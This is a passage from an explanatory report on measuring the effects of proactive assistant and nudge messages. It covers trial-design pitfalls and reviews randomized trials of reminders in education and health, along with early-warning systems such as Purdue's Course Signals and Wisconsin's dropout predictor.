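The effect of a message can depend on how many others a person gets. In one of Qian's mathematical examples, each message improves the final outcome by *b*, but each pair of messages at consecutive decision points reduces it by *a* because they wear the person out. If the trial sends a message with probability *p* at every point, one more message changes the outcome by *b* − 2*ap* on average, with the 2 because a message can form a pair with the one before it and the one after it.

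With *a* and *b* both equal to 1, the results are as follows.

| Share of decision points with a message | Effect of one more message | Total benefit per 100 decision points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.6 | 16 |
| 50% | 0 | 25 |
| 80% | −0.6 | 16 |
| 100% | −1 | 0 |

A trial that sends messages at 20 percent of points would encourage the deployer to send more, and one that sends them at 80 percent would encourage it to send fewer. At 50 percent, an additional message has no benefit, but the program as a whole does the most good. A deployer that compared only one frequency with no messages couldn't tell where its program fell in this table. It would learn much more by randomly assigning people to receive zero, one, three or seven messages a week, but each added group needs enough people of its own.

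A neutral message can separate the effect of what the assistant writes from the effect of hearing from it at all. The bank could send a third group "Your March statement is ready" at the same times as the savings messages. Suppose 30.0 percent of the holdout reach the goal, compared with 30.3 percent of those who get the neutral message and 30.4 percent of those who get savings advice. Most of the benefit then comes from being reminded of the bank, and the bank could drop the advice, which may have been more expensive to write.

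The study still needs a holdout alongside the neutral message, because the neutral message also takes up attention. Savings advice might do better than the neutral message only because customers found the neutral message annoying. The published results also have to include the neutral message's wording. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends describing a placebo in as much detail as the treatment, since different placebos can have different effects.

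### Ways the comparison goes wrong

Contacted users can affect people in the holdout. In the Facebook trial, each close friend assigned to see the reminder banner raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.1 percentage points. People had about five close friends on average, so Jones and colleagues estimate that the messages brought out 90,000 voters directly and another 180,000 through friends. Most people in the holdout had friends who saw the banner, which raised the holdout's turnout too. The difference between the groups therefore left out most of the total effect.

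When users compete, the comparison overstates the benefit instead. An assistant that alerts half its users to canceled restaurant bookings will get them more tables, but mostly ones that the other half would have booked. The trial would show a large benefit, but most of that benefit would disappear once everyone got the alerts. Randomizing whole teams, households or towns reduces both problems, as long as users mostly affect others in their own group.

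Another mistake is to record outcomes only for active users. Facebook also sent some people a phone notification about the election, which led some of them to log in when they otherwise wouldn't have. Among users who logged in that day, people assigned to the banner differed in age from the rest. Jones and colleagues therefore analyzed everyone they had matched to a voting record, including the third of them who hadn't logged in.

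Comparing only the people who open an app can distort the result enough to make a useless message look harmful. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in a holdout open the app and 300 of those 400 pay a bill on time, which is 75 percent. In the outreach group, a useless message leads another 100 people to open the app, and 50 of them pay on time, as they would have anyway. The rate among active users is then 350 out of 500, or 70 percent.

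Leaving out inactive users is sometimes fine. *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (2022) analyzed only people who opened a reading app during the trial. The trial tested the app's story recommendations, which people could see only after opening the app, so the recommendations couldn't affect who opened it at least once. A message sent to a person's phone can affect whether they open an app at all.

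Many tests also end too soon. Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organizations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a seven-week test of a new search feature on more than 1.3 million users of the Chinese app WeChat. The benefit rose sharply for two weeks, then leveled off and shrank slightly, so extending the early trend would have greatly overestimated the later benefit.

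Harm can fade as well. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft test of a page that told people what had changed after an update. Page views fell significantly in the first week, but the difference was no longer significant by the end of the third week. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment with reminder videos, in which the estimated effect on night-time use of the app soon shrank from 87 to 43 percent and eventually to 22 percent.

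*SQR* (2018), a guide to releasing features in stages, warns that teams often leave long-term holdouts running and learn nothing from them. It recommends keeping one only for a clear purpose, such as a strong belief that people will respond differently over time. Outreach usually meets that condition, since novelty wears off and annoyance can build up. A long test of an assistant is also harder to interpret because the company will keep updating it. The result describes the whole series of versions and may not apply to the latest one.

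The last common mistake is to measure many outcomes and report only the best. If a useless message has a 5 percent chance of looking significant on any one measure, it has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of looking significant on at least one of 20 independent measures. Medical trials have this problem even though researchers register their outcomes in advance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites evidence that published outcomes often differ from the registered ones, frequently in favor of statistically significant results.

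A deployer should report its main outcome whatever the result. If another measure looks promising, the deployer can make it the main outcome of a new trial. Or it can require stronger evidence for each measure, such as a p-value below 0.0025 when there are 20 measures.

### Whether it is fair to withhold messages

If a deployer's messages help, a holdout denies that help to people chosen at random. In the bank example, if the true effect is 0.4 percentage points, about 200 of the 50,000 customers in the holdout miss a goal they would otherwise have reached. That loss matters, but the bank didn't know the effect beforehand, and the messages could have done harm. Without a trial, it might send useless messages to millions of customers for years.

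A phased rollout reduces the disadvantage to the comparison group, because everyone eventually gets the messages and chance determines only the order. The bank could divide its customers at random into three waves that start in January, April and July. It would compare the first wave with the other two until April, then the first two with the third until July. Few companies can launch a large feature for everyone on the same day anyway, so a random order may delay hardly anyone.

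The order in which people get access has to be random, however. OpenAI's staged release of Dots doesn't allow a fair comparison because it began with the more expensive plans, and people who pay more for ChatGPT probably differ from other users in income, work and enthusiasm. Anthropic's waitlist for Duet could allow one if the company admitted people in random order, but not if it admitted the most eager people first.

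A phased rollout can't measure benefits that take longer than the wait to appear. In the bank's case, the last comparison ends in July, after six months. People who know they are waiting may also change their behavior. Dodd and colleagues describe a trial of honey as a wound dressing in which patients who had hoped for honey were often disappointed and dropped out. Bank customers might put off saving until the assistant arrives, which would make its messages look more effective than they are.

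When a feature is already available to everyone, a deployer can randomize an invitation to use it. Suppose 30 percent of invited users turn on reminders, compared with 10 percent of the others, and the invited group's overall success rate is 0.4 percentage points higher. Dividing 0.4 by the 0.2 difference in uptake gives an estimated benefit of 2 percentage points for the people the invitation persuaded. This again assumes that the invitation has no effect on anyone else. Nobody loses access, but the trial has to be large because most people ignore the invitation.

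Some alerts are too important to withhold. A bank shouldn't leave customers unaware of a suspicious payment to measure how much the warning helps. It can instead warn every affected customer, randomize the wording, and compare how much money customers lose to fraud with each version.

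## Randomized trials of reminder and advice messages in education and health

Universities and health systems have run many trials of proactive messages, mostly texts that remind people of a task or advise them how to do something. Researchers often call these messages nudges, a broader term for inexpensive changes that steer people's choices without forbidding any of them. Most of these trials are older than today's assistants, but they compare people who got messages with similar people who didn't, and they usually measure outcomes with school or pharmacy records.

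### Student-aid forms and college enrollment

American students must file a long form, the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA), every year to get federal grants or loans for college. Small local trials had suggested that reminders help. *Nudging at scale* (Bird, Castleman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they also help in very large campaigns, one national and one run by a single state. The campaigns reached more than 800,000 students and had no effect on how many received aid or went to college. With so many students, chance is unlikely to explain this result.

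A college may be a better sender than a central organization. Page, Lee and Gehlbach (2020), in *Conditions under which college students can be responsive to nudging*, point out that the messages came from central organizations that the students had no relationship with and may not have expected to hear from. A college knows its students better and can often see which steps each has completed.

From April to August 2016, Georgia State University's chatbot, Pounce, texted a random half of 7,489 admitted students about tasks such as sending a final transcript or proving their immunizations. It texted students about a task only if the university's records showed that they hadn't finished it. Students could text back questions, which the bot answered from a bank of prepared replies or forwarded to staff.

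About a quarter of the students had already committed to Georgia State when the trial began. The university randomized them separately from the rest, so the trial gives a fair comparison within each group.

| | Already committed | Not yet committed |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the trial | 1,948 | 5,541 |
| Replied at least once, if texted | 88.5% | 83.9% |
| Enrolled at Georgia State without the texts | 84.6% | 24.9% |
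| Effect of the texts on enrollment there | +3.3 points | +0.6 points, not significant |

Students who had committed to Georgia State replied at almost the same rate as those who hadn't, but only the committed students clearly benefited. Many of the others were probably going to a different college, so a reminder about Georgia State's immunization form would not help them even if they replied to it. A deployer that saw only the reply rates would have concluded that the bot worked about equally well for both groups.

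The 3.3-point gain is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from just above zero to more than 6 points. It also overstates the increase in students attending any college. Among the committed students, enrollment at two-year colleges fell by 1.3 points, so about two-fifths of the additional Georgia State students would otherwise have started at a two-year college. Each of them added one to the university's enrollment, but their own benefit was the difference between attending Georgia State and attending a two-year college, which may be large but is harder to measure.

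### One chatbot, many requests

In the 2018–19 academic year, Georgia State used Pounce to text already enrolled students. Page and colleagues randomized 7,580 students at the start of the year and another 6,076 in March. About half of each group got the texts. The messages covered academic help, careers and administrative tasks, so readers can compare how well very different requests from the same sender worked.

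| What the texts asked students to do | Effect of being assigned to the texts |
|---|---|
| Pay an overdue balance | +9 points, from 22% |
| File the FAFSA by the end of spring | About +4 points |
| Register for the next fall | +3.2 points by the end of spring, +2.2 by mid-summer |
| Meet an academic advisor | +2 points after a week, from 7%; none after a month |
| Attend a fair on majors, careers and internships | +1 point, from 3.3% |
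| Attend extra teaching sessions | None |

The texts about overdue balances also halved the share of students who had to withdraw that semester because they owed money, which is clearly a benefit to the user. Reply rates can be a poor measure of such benefits. The typical student in the first group received about 57 texts over the year and sent only 3 back. Students settle a bill by paying it or going to an office, and neither counts as a reply.

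Even in this most successful case, the texts made no difference for most students. Of every 100 students with an overdue balance who were assigned to the texts, about 31 resolved it, but 22 of them would have done so anyway. The additional nine are still a very good return for a text that costs almost nothing, since students who don't resolve their balance may end up leaving college.

After a month, students in both groups were equally likely to have met their advisor, so those texts seem only to have brought forward meetings that would have happened anyway.

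The texts had no consistent effect on grades or credits. The effect on registration was more promising, but the university ended the comparison in July 2019 because it judged the results good enough to make withholding the texts unethical. The trial therefore can't show whether the additional students who registered went on to graduate.

### Reminders about coursework

A reminder is less likely to change a grade than to get a bill paid, because grades depend on months of work. *Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a chatbot in two large online courses at Georgia State, American government and microeconomics. The trial included 2,483 students between fall 2021 and spring 2023. The outreach group got two or three texts a week for a semester, with due dates, notes about missing assignments and invitations to ask questions. Both groups also got their instructors'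 usual emails and the university's general reminders, so the trial measures only the added effect of the course texts.

The course texts raised the share of students earning an A or B by 4 percentage points, from 61 percent. The average final grade rose by 1.8 points out of 100 (95 percent interval about −0.6 to 4.2). Meyer and colleagues tested eight measures of final performance, and after they corrected for the number of measures, the p-value for earning an A or B was 0.09. The texts probably helped a little, but the evidence is weaker than it is for the result on overdue balances.

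About half the students in the outreach group replied, and their final grades were 10.9 points higher than those of students who didn't, even after adjustment for factors such as high school grades. If the texts helped only the students who replied, the overall average effect of 1.8 points would imply an average gain of about 3.6 points among them, using the method from the previous section. Differences between the students would then account for roughly two-thirds of the 10.9-point gap. The true share is probably higher, since students can hand in a late assignment after a reminder without texting back.

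Women in microeconomics who were assigned to receive the texts scored 7 points higher than other women in the course, while men showed no gain. The difference remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of grade measures. But it didn't appear in the government course, and the researchers compared many groups of students, so researchers should test it in another trial before anyone builds a program on it.

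The texts also had no detectable effect on students' other courses or their next semester. Students seem to have followed the specific advice, such as going to tutoring, without learning to organize themselves better.

### Coaching by text in Toronto

Researchers at the University of Toronto aimed for that larger change. Over several years, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic (2020), in *The Remarkable Unresponsiveness of College Students to Nudging*, randomized almost 20,000 students in first-year economics courses to a personality test, which served as the control, or to one of four kinds of coaching:

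- an online exercise of an hour or more about goals and study methods
- the exercise followed by text messages that mostly didn't ask for a reply
- the exercise followed by text conversations with an older student who acted as a coach
- the exercise followed by regular meetings with a coach in person.

The text conversations were popular. More than 65 percent of students who gave a phone number replied to their coach at least once in the first semester, and in the first month a third to a half replied every week. In an end-of-semester survey, 87 percent said the university should offer the program to the next year's students. The researchers also contacted some students who had never replied, and these students said they were too busy to answer but found the messages helpful and wanted to keep getting them.

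The coaching had little effect on first-semester grades. The control group averaged 69.2 percent, and the largest of the four effects was about a quarter of a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 8 percent of a standard deviation, or about 1.1 points. The coaching also had no clear effect on how many students returned for a second year.

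The students did study more, by about two and a quarter hours a week. In the researchers' data, 13 more hours of study a week went with math grades 5.7 points higher. If extra study causes all of that difference, the increase in study time would raise grades by only about 1 point, an effect too small for the trial to rule out. The coaching may therefore have increased study time as intended but barely changed grades, because a larger improvement in grades would require a much bigger increase in study time.

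Students who learned that good grades were harder to get than they had thought mostly lowered their expectations and kept studying as much as before. Many lowered them around the seventh week, soon after their first midterms. Oreopoulos and Petronijevic suggest that this may be a better time for personal help than the start of the year.

A second set of trials had similar results. In *When Studying and Nudging Don't Go as Planned*, Oreopoulos, Patterson and colleagues had more than 9,000 students at three colleges plan a weekly schedule, then sent them study reminders or coaching by text. Participation was high and study time rose slightly at two of the colleges, but academic results didn't improve.

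The best argument for the Toronto program is that students care about more than grades. *Improving non-academic student outcomes using online and text-message coaching* (Oreopoulos, Petronijevic and colleagues, 2020) reports that in one year of the trials, with more than 3,000 students on the main campus, coaching by text raised an index of well-being by 4 percent of a standard deviation. Most of the gain came from a stronger sense of belonging and of support from the university. The researchers argue that this may justify such a cheap program even if grades stay the same. They may be right, but the effect is tiny, and students who have received friendly texts all semester may feel obliged to rate the university well.

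In an early trial, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic found that in-person coaching raised average grades by 0.3 standard deviations, while texts had no effect. But only 24 students had been offered a coach. After the researchers offered coaches to 66 more the next year, the combined effect on first-semester grades was no longer significant. Personal coaching may still work, since 90 students are too few to rule out a useful benefit.

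### Refilling heart medicines

Text messages seem much better suited to prompting prescription refills than to raising course grades. A refill is a specific task, and pharmacy records show which patients are late and whether they then collect the medicine. In *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence*, Ho, Glorioso and colleagues tested text messages about refills with 9,501 patients in three Colorado health systems. Each patient had a condition such as high blood pressure or diabetes and had gone at least seven days without refilling a medicine for it.

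A computer assigned the patients to usual care or to one of three kinds of text. In the examples in PCMed Project's *RCT Results*, the generic version told patients they were due to refill a named drug. The behavioral version used persuasion techniques and invited a reply, such as pressing 1 to promise a refill soon. The third version added a chatbot. The trial's protocol, *The NUDGE trial pragmatic trial to enhance cardiovascular medication adherence*, describes the chatbot as interactive and based on artificial intelligence.

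The main outcome was the share of days in the next year when the patient had medicine available, as estimated from refills. The reply rates below come from patient counts in a follow-up analysis, *Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence* (Shore-Plavec, Zucker and colleagues, 2025).

| Group | Replied at least once | Days with medicine available |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Not texted | 60.6% |
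| Generic texts | 40% | 62.0% |
| Behavioral texts | 49% | 62.3% |
| Behavioral texts and chatbot | 52% | 63.0% |

The more elaborate messages got many more replies, but the share of days on which patients had medicine hardly differed between the three versions. None was significantly better than usual care once Ho and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. A team choosing by reply rate would have confidently picked the chatbot, and patients would have gained at most about one more day with medicine in every hundred.

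The texts may still have helped slightly. An average gain of about 2 percentage points means about seven more days of medicine a year per patient, which could be worthwhile across millions of patients. But the trial can't reliably distinguish a gain that small from no gain.

The follow-up also compared patients who replied to the texts with patients who didn't. After adjustment for age, health and other characteristics, the share of days on which patients had medicine was 15.2 percentage points higher among those who replied. Among patients who replied "STOP", which ended their part in the study, it was still 9.6 points higher than among those who didn't reply. The texts can hardly explain a full year of better refills in patients who had stopped receiving them. More likely, people who answer a text from their clinic, even to refuse more, tend to have a working phone number and pay attention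 to their health.

The title of the follow-up states that engagement "improves" adherence, although Shore-Plavec and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that they can't determine cause. If the texts had helped only the patients who replied, a 2-point average gain would mean a gain of about 4 points for those patients, and the remaining 11 points would have been there without the texts.

Other studies only compare people who responded to messages with people who didn't. In *Interaction with SMS text-reminders correlate with improved medication adherence and readmission rates*, heart-failure patients who used a text reminder service were less likely to return to the hospital. The researchers call for a randomized trial because the patients who used the service may already have differed from those who didn't. A trial described in the review *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve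 Lipid Management* gives some reason to doubt that the reminders helped. Among 1,424 Australian heart patients, a year of customized texts had no effect on cholesterol or on whether patients took their medicine.

### Apps for drinking less and walking more

Trials of two health apps mainly measured what people did within an hour of a message. One was Drink Less, a British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. In 2023 Bell and colleagues reported a micro-randomized trial with 350 new users over their first 30 days. At eight every evening, a computer randomly assigned each user to get a notification or not. People were 3.5 times as likely to open the app in the next hour if they got one.

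The researchers also assigned some users to get the standard notification every day and others to get none for the whole month. The notifications got people to open the app that evening, but how long people kept using it didn't differ significantly between these groups. The trial didn't test whether the notifications reduced drinking. People who open the app to record a drink may or may not drink less as a result.

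The trial of HeartSteps, the walking app from the previous section, measured something closer to the outcome because the phone or wristband counted steps. The trial ran for six weeks with 44 adults, and the app could make a suggestion up to five times a day. On average, a suggestion raised steps in the next half hour by 14 percent, or 35 steps (p = 0.06). The increase was 66 percent, or 167 steps, at the start of the trial, but it shrank over the weeks.

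At the average effect, five suggestions a day would add only 175 steps, less than two minutes of walking. Suggestions to go for a walk had a larger effect than average, while suggestions to stand up and move had no detectable effect. Some of the added steps may also have come from walks that people would otherwise have taken later in the day.

### Responses and outcomes side by side

| Messages and recipients | Response or activity | Effect on the outcome | Period |
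|---|---|---|---|
| FAFSA campaigns, high school seniors | Over 800,000 students reached | None on aid or college enrollment | Through college entry |
| Georgia State admissions texts, committed students | 88.5% replied | Enrollment there +3.3 points | April to fall |
| Georgia State texts to enrolled students | About 3 replies per 57 texts | Overdue balances resolved +9 points; grades unchanged | Up to a year |
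| Georgia State course texts | About half replied | A or B grades +4 points; average grade +1.8, not significant | One semester |
| Toronto coaching by text | Over 65% replied | About two more hours of study a week; grades unchanged | One semester |
| Heart medicine texts | 47% replied | Days with medicine about +2 points, not significant | 12 months |
| Drink Less notifications | Opening the app 3.5 times as likely | Drinking not tested | One hour, over 30 days |
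| HeartSteps suggestions | Not a measure in the trial | Steps +14%, fading from +66% | Half an hour, over six weeks |

Reply rates are a very poor guide to which of these eight programs worked, and ranking the programs by them would get the order badly wrong. The messages about overdue balances produced the largest gain, though the program that sent them got few replies. The coaches in Toronto had long conversations with students, but the students' grades stayed the same. Eight programs are too few to calculate a useful correlation, and a reply means something different in each.

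### How large the effects of nudges usually are

These trials may not be typical. In 2022 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 trials by two large American nudge units, teams that test such ideas for government agencies. They included all of the units' trials, published or not, which covered 23 million people. The nudges in the journal trials raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the units' trials.

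DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials. A trial with a standard error of 3 points gives a statistically significant result only if its estimate is at least 5.9 points. If the true effect is 1.4 points and journals publish only significant positive results, every published estimate from trials of that size will be at least four times too high, even if every researcher is honest. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in what the nudges were and how they worked.

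In the same year, Mertens and colleagues combined a still wider collection of more than 450 results from over 200 publications and found that nudges had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a method that estimates how many disappointing results are missing, and the average fell to 0.04, with an interval from zero to 0.14. They concluded that no evidence remained that nudges work on average, though some kinds may.

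The two teams disagreed mainly about the size of the publication bias. Mertens and colleagues had found signs of it themselves and calculated that the average effect would be 0.08 if the bias were severe. No method can recover the results of unpublished trials with certainty, and an average over everything from default settings to cafeteria layouts doesn't describe the effect of any particular message.

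The units' complete records are therefore especially useful, and they fit the lower estimates. For an action that half of people would take anyway, an effect of 0.04 standard deviations is about 1.6 percentage points, close to the 1.4 points in the units' records. An effect of 0.43 would be about 17 points. A deployer planning a trial of a new reminder should probably expect a gain of one or two points and recruit enough people to detect it. A deployer who sees a gain of 10 points in a small trial should repeat the trial before believing the result.

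### What the successful messages had in common

The most useful comparison is between messages within Georgia State's trial of enrolled students, because the sender and channel stayed the same. Messages worked best when they concerned a specific task with a deadline and a penalty for missing it. A student who ignores an overdue balance may lose their place at the university within weeks, while one who skips a careers fair notices no consequence. Page and colleagues draw the same conclusion and link it to the Toronto results, where the goal was a lasting habit rather than an action on a particular day.

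Deadlines alone aren't enough, since the FAFSA has them too. The Georgia State texts also told students something they might not have known, such as that a hold was blocking their registration. Most high school seniors who plan to go to college have presumably heard of the FAFSA several times before they get a message from a national campaign, so another message adds little and can make them feel guilty.

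A sender with access to records can find the people who would learn something from the message. If only 5 percent of students have an overdue balance, 95 percent of the texts sent to everyone are wasted, and students learn to ignore the sender. Texting everyone also dilutes the average effect. A gain of 9 percentage points among that 5 percent is less than half a point across all students, which only a very large trial could detect. Records also show the university when a student has paid, so it can stop sending reminders.

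There also have to be few steps between the message and the outcome. A text about a bill only has to get someone to pay it. A text about study habits has to change how someone plans the week, then how much they study, then how much they learn, and finally how they do on the exam. If each of these four steps passes on half of the effect, a sixteenth is left. The Toronto trial measured two of the steps and found a decent effect on study time but almost none on grades.

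The heart medicine trial is the main problem for this explanation. The text message concerned a specific overdue task, the sender had the pharmacy records, and the trial measured the action that the text asked for. Yet the gain was at most small. One possible reason is that patients who were late with a refill often knew it already. They may have stopped because of the cost or side effects, or because they felt fine, and a reminder doesn't change any of those. Refills also come due every month or so for years, so one refill is worth much less than one paid tuition bill.

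These explanations came after the results, and with so few trials that differ in so many ways, one can nearly always find a pattern that fits. Georgia State's urgent messages also tended to be its most targeted, so even that trial doesn't show how much of the success came from the deadline and how much from the records. A deployer could separate the two by randomizing both, for example by telling some customers only that bills are due on Friday and others that their own bill is still unpaid.

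### From fixed texts to assistants that adapt

None of the chatbots at Georgia State composed its own answers the way today's assistants do. This is true even of the course chatbot, although the current version of the paper on it, *Let's Chat*, appeared in June 2026. A current assistant could answer more questions, remember earlier conversations and write a different message for each person, so the disappointing results might not hold for it.

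The Toronto coaches are the best available evidence on whether more responsive conversation would raise grades. These human coaches were chosen for their grades and their experience of helping others, and they could adapt to whatever a student wrote. The researchers encouraged them to follow up on problems the student had mentioned. If the fixed texts lacked only responsive conversation, the coaches should have raised grades, but they did not do so noticeably. An AI assistant has some advantages over them, since it can reply at three in the morning and explain the economics as well as encourage the student. But better conversation alone seems unlikely to turn two more hours of study into much better grades.

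The heart medicine trial also gives reason not to expect much from adaptation. Its chatbot version got the most replies but added almost no benefit over the simplest text. *Behavioral nudges as patient decision support for medication adherence*, in Physician's Weekly, describes a more encouraging trial of 182 heart patients. Machine learning chose the content, timing and frequency of messages based on each person's motivations, circumstances and medical risk. Over 12 months, patients who got the messages had statins, which lower cholesterol, available on about 74 percent of days, compared with 64 percent in the control group (p = 0.04). Large gains in small trials tend to shrink when the trial is repeated, but this result is a good reason to run a larger one.

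Adapting messages to a person's situation has better support than adapting their style. Pounce's texts to students with overdue balances required a record of who owed money but no clever writing. A personal assistant has different records from a university's. It may have access to an emailed bill and a calendar showing that the student has a free hour at four, but not to a registration hold that appears only in the university's system. One advantage it has over the national FAFSA campaigns is that its users chose it and expect to hear from it.

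The biggest difference between these messages and an assistant is that an assistant can do part of the task. Page and colleagues describe earlier research in which families got help completing the FAFSA while having their taxes done, which greatly increased the number who filed, received aid and went to college. Reminders about the same form, sent to hundreds of thousands of students, had no effect. The families who got help still had to agree, but somebody else did most of the paperwork.

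The trials of reminders are a fairly good guide to an assistant that only tells people to do something, and they suggest that its effects will be modest. They are a much poorer guide to an assistant that fills in the form for them. An assistant that notices an overdue refill and offers to order it is closer to the tax preparer than to the text message. But someone who stopped taking a medicine because of its side effects needs to talk to a doctor, and an automatic refill would improve the pharmacy's records without helping that person.

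## Early-warning systems in schools and universities

Georgia State could text students about an overdue balance using only a record of who owed money. An early-warning system instead has to predict trouble, such as failing a course or dropping out. In schools, the alert usually goes to a teacher or counselor, who has to act before the student can benefit.

### From records to help

Wisconsin's education department ran one such system, the Dropout Early Warning System, from 2012 to 2023. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked.

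1. The department collected more than 40 facts about each middle-school student, such as test scores, family income, race and the size of the school.
2. A model trained on earlier students, whose results the state already knew, estimated each student's chance of finishing high school on time.
3. A cutoff turned this score into a label. Students with an estimated chance below about 75.5 percent were high risk, those between there and about 81.5 percent were moderate risk, and the rest were low risk.
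4. The department advised schools to act on high-risk students first. Help could include tutoring or counseling, and each school chose its own.

Schools received the labels twice a year as a list of names marked green, yellow or red, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). About 11 percent of students got a red label and 6 percent a yellow one.

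Many schools use simpler systems that look only at attendance, behavior and coursework. Universities often add activity in online course software, and some researchers have tried e-book logs and Wi-Fi connections, as *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) recounts. The paper also mentions a model that predicted final grades with about 94 percent accuracy by the sixth week. High accuracy can be misleading when most students pass. If 90 percent of students pass a course, a program that predicts a pass for everyone is 90 percent accurate but finds nobody who needs help. As *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016) describes, waiting longer improves the predictions but leaves less time to help.

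Alerts and meetings are easy to count, but they fall in the middle of this chain. If Wisconsin had raised its cutoff, thousands more students would have been labeled red the same day, but schools would have had the same number of counselors. A college can also fill its advisors' calendars by requiring students to meet with an advisor before registering for classes.

*Using Technology to Redesign College Advising and Student Support* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues) reports a randomized trial of more active advising at three colleges. Students heard from their college more often and had slightly more meetings with advisors, and at two of the colleges more students got early alerts. None of this improved their academic results. At one college, students earned slightly fewer credits, most likely because some couldn't register until they had attended a required meeting.

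### Course Signals at Purdue

Purdue University built Course Signals, which many later systems copied. It estimated a student's risk of doing poorly in a course from their grades so far, their activity in the course software and their academic background, then showed the result as a red, yellow or green light. Instructors could then message the student, for instance to suggest visiting the tutoring center.

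In a 2012 article in EDUCAUSE Review, Purdue staff compared students by how many Signals courses they had taken.

| Signals courses taken | Students | Retained after one year | Retained after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,134 | 83.4% | 69.4% |
| One | 1,311 | 96.6% | 86.5% |
| Two or more | 207 | 97.6% | 93.2% |

The next year Purdue Today (2013) announced that Signals had raised six-year graduation rates by 21.48 percent among students who had taken at least two Signals courses. Matthew Pistilli, one of the researchers, called two "the magic number" and suggested that students change their habits when two instructors give them the same advice.

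Mike Caulfield, who worked in educational technology at another university, gave a simpler explanation in Hapgood's *Why the Course Signals Math Does Not Add Up* (2013). Students who stay at Purdue longer take more courses, so they have more chances to come across Signals. Similarly, people who have had many car accidents live longer on average than people who have had few, because every year of life is another chance to have one.

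An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose Signals has no effect. Of 10,000 new students, 2,000 take five courses and leave after one semester, and 8,000 take ten courses and finish the year. Which courses use Signals is random. The table gives the average share of students who finish the year.

| Signals courses taken | If 5% of courses use Signals | If 25% of courses use Signals |
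|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 49% |
| One | 86% | 65% |
| Two or more | 94% | 89% |

In the last column, students who take two or more Signals courses are 40 percentage points more likely to finish the year than students who take none. The whole gap arises because students who stay at the university longer have time to take more courses. About 76 percent of the students who finish the year happen to take at least two Signals courses, compared with 37 percent of those who leave.

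Counting only the Signals courses that students took in their first semester removes the error. Every student then has five chances to take one, and 80 percent finish the year in every row.

Alfred Essa, who led analytics research at the publisher McGraw-Hill Education, ran a fuller simulation in which students got chocolates at random instead of Signals courses. e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless* reports that students who got more chocolates seemed to stay enrolled more often, although the chocolates had no effect.

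Caulfield also noticed that the apparent benefit of taking one Signals course disappeared as the program grew. Among students who started in 2007, those with one Signals course were far more likely to return for a second year than those with none. Among students who started in 2009, they were no more likely to return. Caulfield argued that once more courses used Signals, even students who left early had often taken one. This can't fully explain the change, because students with one course keep an advantage over students with none in the example above. The groups at Purdue probably also differed in preparation, since Signals ran mostly in introductory courses that well-prepared students could skip.

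*Student retention software comes under microscope* (Straumsheim, 2013) quotes Pistilli defending the study as "just a straightforward analysis of retention rates" and acknowledging that more research was needed. Purdue didn't publish a corrected analysis. According to e-Literate's *68 Percent of Statistics Are Meaningless, Purdue University Edition*, two years after the critique a university spokesman was still citing graduation rates 20 percent higher.

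The critics showed that Purdue's figures would look much the same if Signals had failed to keep students enrolled, but they didn't prove that it had failed. In *Purdue Course Signals Data Issue Explainer*, Caulfield (2013) expected the true effect to be positive but well below 21 percent.

Purdue's results on grades still stand, because they compared each course with an earlier semester of the same course under the same professor. In statistics, for example, the share of students with a D or F fell from 31 to 14 percent. But the semesters weren't randomized, and other things at Purdue were changing. Hapgood's *Course Signals and Analytics* (2012) reports that two-year retention among students who had never taken a Signals course rose from 73 to 82 percent between the 2007 and 2009 groups. Signals may well have improved grades, though probably by less than these comparisons suggest.

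The maker of an assistant could easily repeat Purdue's mistake by comparing users who received many messages with users who received few, because people who keep an app longer receive more messages.

### Accurate predictions in Wisconsin

Perdomo and colleagues studied about 215,000 Wisconsin students and found that the state predicted on-time graduation well. Nearly 97 percent of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk students and just under 70 percent of high-risk students. High-risk students were about three times as likely as Wisconsin students overall not to graduate on time.

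The system still missed many students because the low-risk group was so large. Out of 1,000 students, about 110 had a red label, and at least 33 of them didn't graduate on time. Another 830 had a green label, and about 25 of them didn't graduate on time either. Roughly a third of the students who needed help got no alert from the system.

Accuracy can't show whether the alerts helped. If a red label leads to tutoring that helps the student graduate, the label counts as a false alarm. If that happened with every flagged student, the system's positive predictive value would be zero.

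To estimate the benefit, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just above and just below a cutoff. A student with a score of 75.4 percent got a high-risk label and one with 75.6 percent got a moderate-risk label, although the two were practically alike. If the high-risk label brought useful help, students just below the cutoff should have graduated at a higher rate than those just above it.

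Among 1,888 students very close to the cutoff, being labeled high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent interval −2 to 11.6). Being labeled moderate-risk rather than low-risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). A true gain of 4.8 points would be about the difference between a below-average school and a very good one, but the results are also consistent with no benefit. The method covers only students near a cutoff, so it would miss help that reached everyone on the list equally.

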